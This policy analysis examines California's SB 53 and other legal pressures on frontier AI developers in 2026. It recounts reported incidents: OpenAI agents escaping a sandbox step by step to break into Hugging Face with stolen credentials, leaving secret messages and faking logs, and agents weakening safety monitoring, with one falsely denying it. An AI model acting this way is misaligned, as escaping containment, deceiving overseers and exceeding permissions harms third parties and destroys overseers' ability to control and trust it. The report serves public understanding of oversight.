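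The public also has little trust in companies to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to do so, down from 31 per cent in 2025. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. They want the government to act, but the result doesn't show whether they favour published safety frameworks, licensed verifiers or a power to block releases. None of these questions covered whether a federal law should override state ones, the issue that has divided Congress most.

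### Why broad support has not produced a federal law

Few people seem to choose candidates based on AI policy. Rogelberg reports that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue it tracked but still ranked 29th of 39. A member of Congress who ignores a popular AI proposal loses little if voters choose candidates based on prices, health care or war. But an investor who gives $25 million to a super PAC cares enough about AI policy to remember how members voted.

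Voters' concerns about AI also point to different laws. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people in March, 79 per cent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Other voters worry about data centres or children's use of chatbots. Politicians can respond to any of these concerns without regulating frontier models, as Cruz did when he put child safety ahead of his frontier AI bill in the summer.

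Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. That makes bipartisan bills easier to write, but it gives party leaders less reason to spend scarce floor time on them. Sixty-seven per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which makes him the obvious target for voters who want regulation, but he was not on the ballot in November and can still veto a bill.

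Leading the Future's losses make a national standard on its terms less likely, but opponents of strict rules still need only 41 senators to block a bill. They don't have to win over the public if voters in those senators' states care more about other issues.

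## What the laws in force have changed at the companies

SB 53 was the only state frontier law that developers had to obey in 2026, because New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. California announced no fine under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The law led companies to publish new documents, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of not following the documents it had published. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but under much older laws.

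### A second set of safety frameworks

Before SB 53, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks and published safety reports with their major models. The clearest change is that Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to comply with the law and kept the first as company policy.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by models and loss of control. Anthropic described much of the framework as an evolution of what the company had done for years, and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

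OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and until then seems to have relied on its older Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the new document commits OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, so the new document added to OpenAI's commitments, at least on paper. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, describes the result as two tracks, a voluntary policy that a company can revise whenever it wants and a legal one that it "cannot quietly walk back".

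Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024. In September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, it added harmful manipulation to the risks the framework covers. The main change for Google in January 2026 was a legal duty to follow its published framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies twice a year. KQED, which reported the finding in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, gives no dates, so some of these changes may predate the law, but Anthropic's did not.

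Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of compliance with SB 53. The institute's ratings cover safety practices in general, and officials have not yet settled some of the questions such a study depends on. In November the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) listed choices California still had to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the office is gaining at least some specialist staff.

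### Why SB 53 did not hold Anthropic to its pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had labelled voluntary two months earlier. California took no public action over the change.

The attorney general could have argued the label did not matter. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the Responsible Scaling Policy fits that description. But the law requires a developer to publish and follow "a" framework, which suggests one is enough. Winning would also have achieved little, because SB 53 allows a company to rewrite its framework if it explains the change publicly, as Anthropic did.

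Under SB 53, the attorney general could sue Anthropic if it falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, because that would be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The law does not stop Anthropic from revising the policy.

Keeping two documents may be useful because the voluntary policy leaves room for goals the company may miss. If everything a company published about safety became enforceable, its lawyers would advise it to delete the most ambitious parts. But with two documents, the company can leave a promise to stop, the one most likely to conflict with commercial pressure, in the document it is free to change.

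### The Midas Project's allegations

The first known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI called the rating a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that the rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

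OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of Encode disagreed. The company said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

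If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI benefited from both writing the rule and interpreting it on the day of the release. A court could reject that interpretation, but only if somebody brought a case. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome has become public.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year by not publishing the risk tiers described in its new framework. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and did not mention the tiers in any of their system cards. At the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, three would cost OpenAI $3 million.

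OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices met particular legal requirements.

This allegation is stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, and those risks include a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's best defence would be that other tests in the system cards cover the subject under a different name. An independent auditor with access to the company's records could probably have settled the question quickly, but California legislators had removed compulsory audits from the bill. The state has not announced a decision on this allegation either.

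### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's account, based largely on OpenAI's, describes these steps:

1. OpenAI confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages.
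2. The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to enter OpenAI's research network.
3. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access.
4. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials, among other methods.

About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later.

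At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Many people had expected the law to require one. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the attack against the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. That category applies only if a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and catastrophic risk is materially increased.

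Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's agents might have met the first two conditions for requiring a report. KQED read the law more strictly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena considered catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, since the actual harm was so limited, and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report.

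In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Late in August, more than two weeks after the official gave the state's view, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This evidence makes the first condition much easier to meet. The agents' ability to coordinate an attack while falsifying their logs is arguably also evidence of increased catastrophic risk. California has not publicly changed its position.

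Officials might have learned little even from a compulsory report. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary, and OpenAI's voluntary account contained more than that. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because the vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

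### Which of the other incidents counted

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the 16th, most of them from May or June. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November, mentions several. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI agents had also taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one had then falsely denied it.

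The table applies SB 53's definition to five of these incidents.

| Incident | Did it injure anyone? | Did agents deceive their developer? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | No | Yes, with faked logs | The state said no, but this is now arguable |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government health database | Not as far as is known | No public evidence | Probably not |
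| An Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false murder tip | Not as far as is known | No public evidence; the false tip went to the police | Probably not |
| An Anthropic model gets past a paywall to Georgia vote counts | Not as far as is known | No public evidence | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents weaken safety monitoring | Not as far as is known | Yes, in at least one case | Possibly, if it showed materially higher catastrophic risk |

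The weakened monitoring fits the deception category best, because it apparently happened during ordinary work. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. Whether the law required a report would depend on how dangerous the episode was, which OpenAI is best placed to judge. Arnold and Llerena criticise the state laws because a developer must establish that an event was deceptive and dangerous before it has to report it, although officials need the report to help establish this.

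### What California knows and can disclose

The public cannot tell whether any developer has filed an incident report. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page for the state's reporting portal, gives no count, and the California Legislature exempted the reports from public records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information. The report must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity or public safety, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

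Legislators do not seem to know much more. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The best information came from the attorney general's investigation. In September, Rob Bonta announced an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told the investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

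If those 80 incidents resembled the ones OpenAI had published, SB 53 probably required the company to report few or none of them. Judging by the public record, California therefore learned far more about loss of control from an ordinary legal investigation than from its incident-reporting system.

Outside investigators also depended on OpenAI's permission. METR and Redwood examined only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report was valuable, but officials could not learn from it whether managers had ignored warnings.

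### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and obstructing his investigation, mostly by sending public information and heavily summarised accounts of incidents. OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

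The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which deals with interference with rights that a whole community shares. It does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still matter because a business practice that breaks another statute can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

These older laws have two advantages for the state. Bonta does not have to prove that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident, and he can ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 lets him seek only fines. Such an order could require a frontier developer to adopt safety measures that legislators chose not to mandate.

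The standard fines are lower. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both entities, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. If a court counted each time OpenAI had misled people about its testing as a violation, the total penalty could be much higher than SB 53's fines.

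But a lawsuit is slow. California sued about four months after the attack, and a trial could be years away. OpenAI can continue its research in the meantime unless a judge temporarily orders it to stop.

### The Federal Trade Commission and other cases

The Federal Trade Commission can also act without a frontier AI law. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and could change how the company designs its models.

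The commission's main power covers unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Since the 1990s, the commission has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could do the same to developers that break their own safety frameworks. SB 53 may help indirectly because it makes developers publish statements that investigators can compare with the developers' conduct.

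The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It has to obtain an order, and the company faces heavy penalties if it then breaks that order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it, a long gap by the standards of AI development. The commission's chairman also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, whose voluntary accord depends on cooperation from the companies under investigation.

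Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have also sued, filing the November complaint that lists the agent incidents. They want a court to order changes at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that were not themselves attacked by an agent.

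Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and product liability. The case mainly concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users and has little to do with catastrophic risk. But if a court treats ChatGPT as a product, lawyers could make the same argument after an accident involving a frontier model. A coalition of state attorneys general has also demanded more information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

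Criminal law is a poor fit for these incidents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that the same intrusion would probably have violated the federal anti-hacking law if a foreign state had carried it out. But that law generally requires intent, and although OpenAI told its agents to hack a test system, nobody appears to have told them to attack Hugging Face.

### Separating SB 53's effect from other pressures

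After the attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). In August it announced that its next model, Astra, had reached a critical level of cyber capability, and it paused some internal work on it until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026).

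The pause is the best candidate for a change in a developer's conduct caused by SB 53. Since January the law has required OpenAI to follow its own framework, so ignoring the framework's highest risk level could have led to a fine. But OpenAI might well have paused the work without SB 53. Its agents had just broken into another company, it was under intense public scrutiny, and its corporate customers would have wanted to know whether its models might attack them.

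European law pushes developers in the same direction. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and its code of practice identifies four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's new framework uses the same four. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation, so the European code better explains why OpenAI and Google DeepMind include that category. The law firm Steptoe advised companies to consider the two laws together. A company that follows this advice may write one document for both, which would make it almost impossible to tell which law led to a particular promise.

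SB 53 also mirrors existing industry practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules by the think tank CSIS, found this to be true of the state proposals that became law. Companies may therefore be complying without having changed what they do.

Meta is a slightly better test of SB 53's effect because it refused to sign the European code in July 2025, although the AI Act still applies to it. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among the companies that weakened their promises to pause, which does not suggest that SB 53 made Meta more cautious.

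SB 53's effects should be easiest to identify where it requires something that developers had little other reason to do, such as sending California regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. But those summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether companies send them or whether writing them has changed any plans. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide better evidence, since the state can ask the court to make the company hand over internal records. Those records might show whether anyone there mentioned SB 53 when deciding to pause work on Astra.
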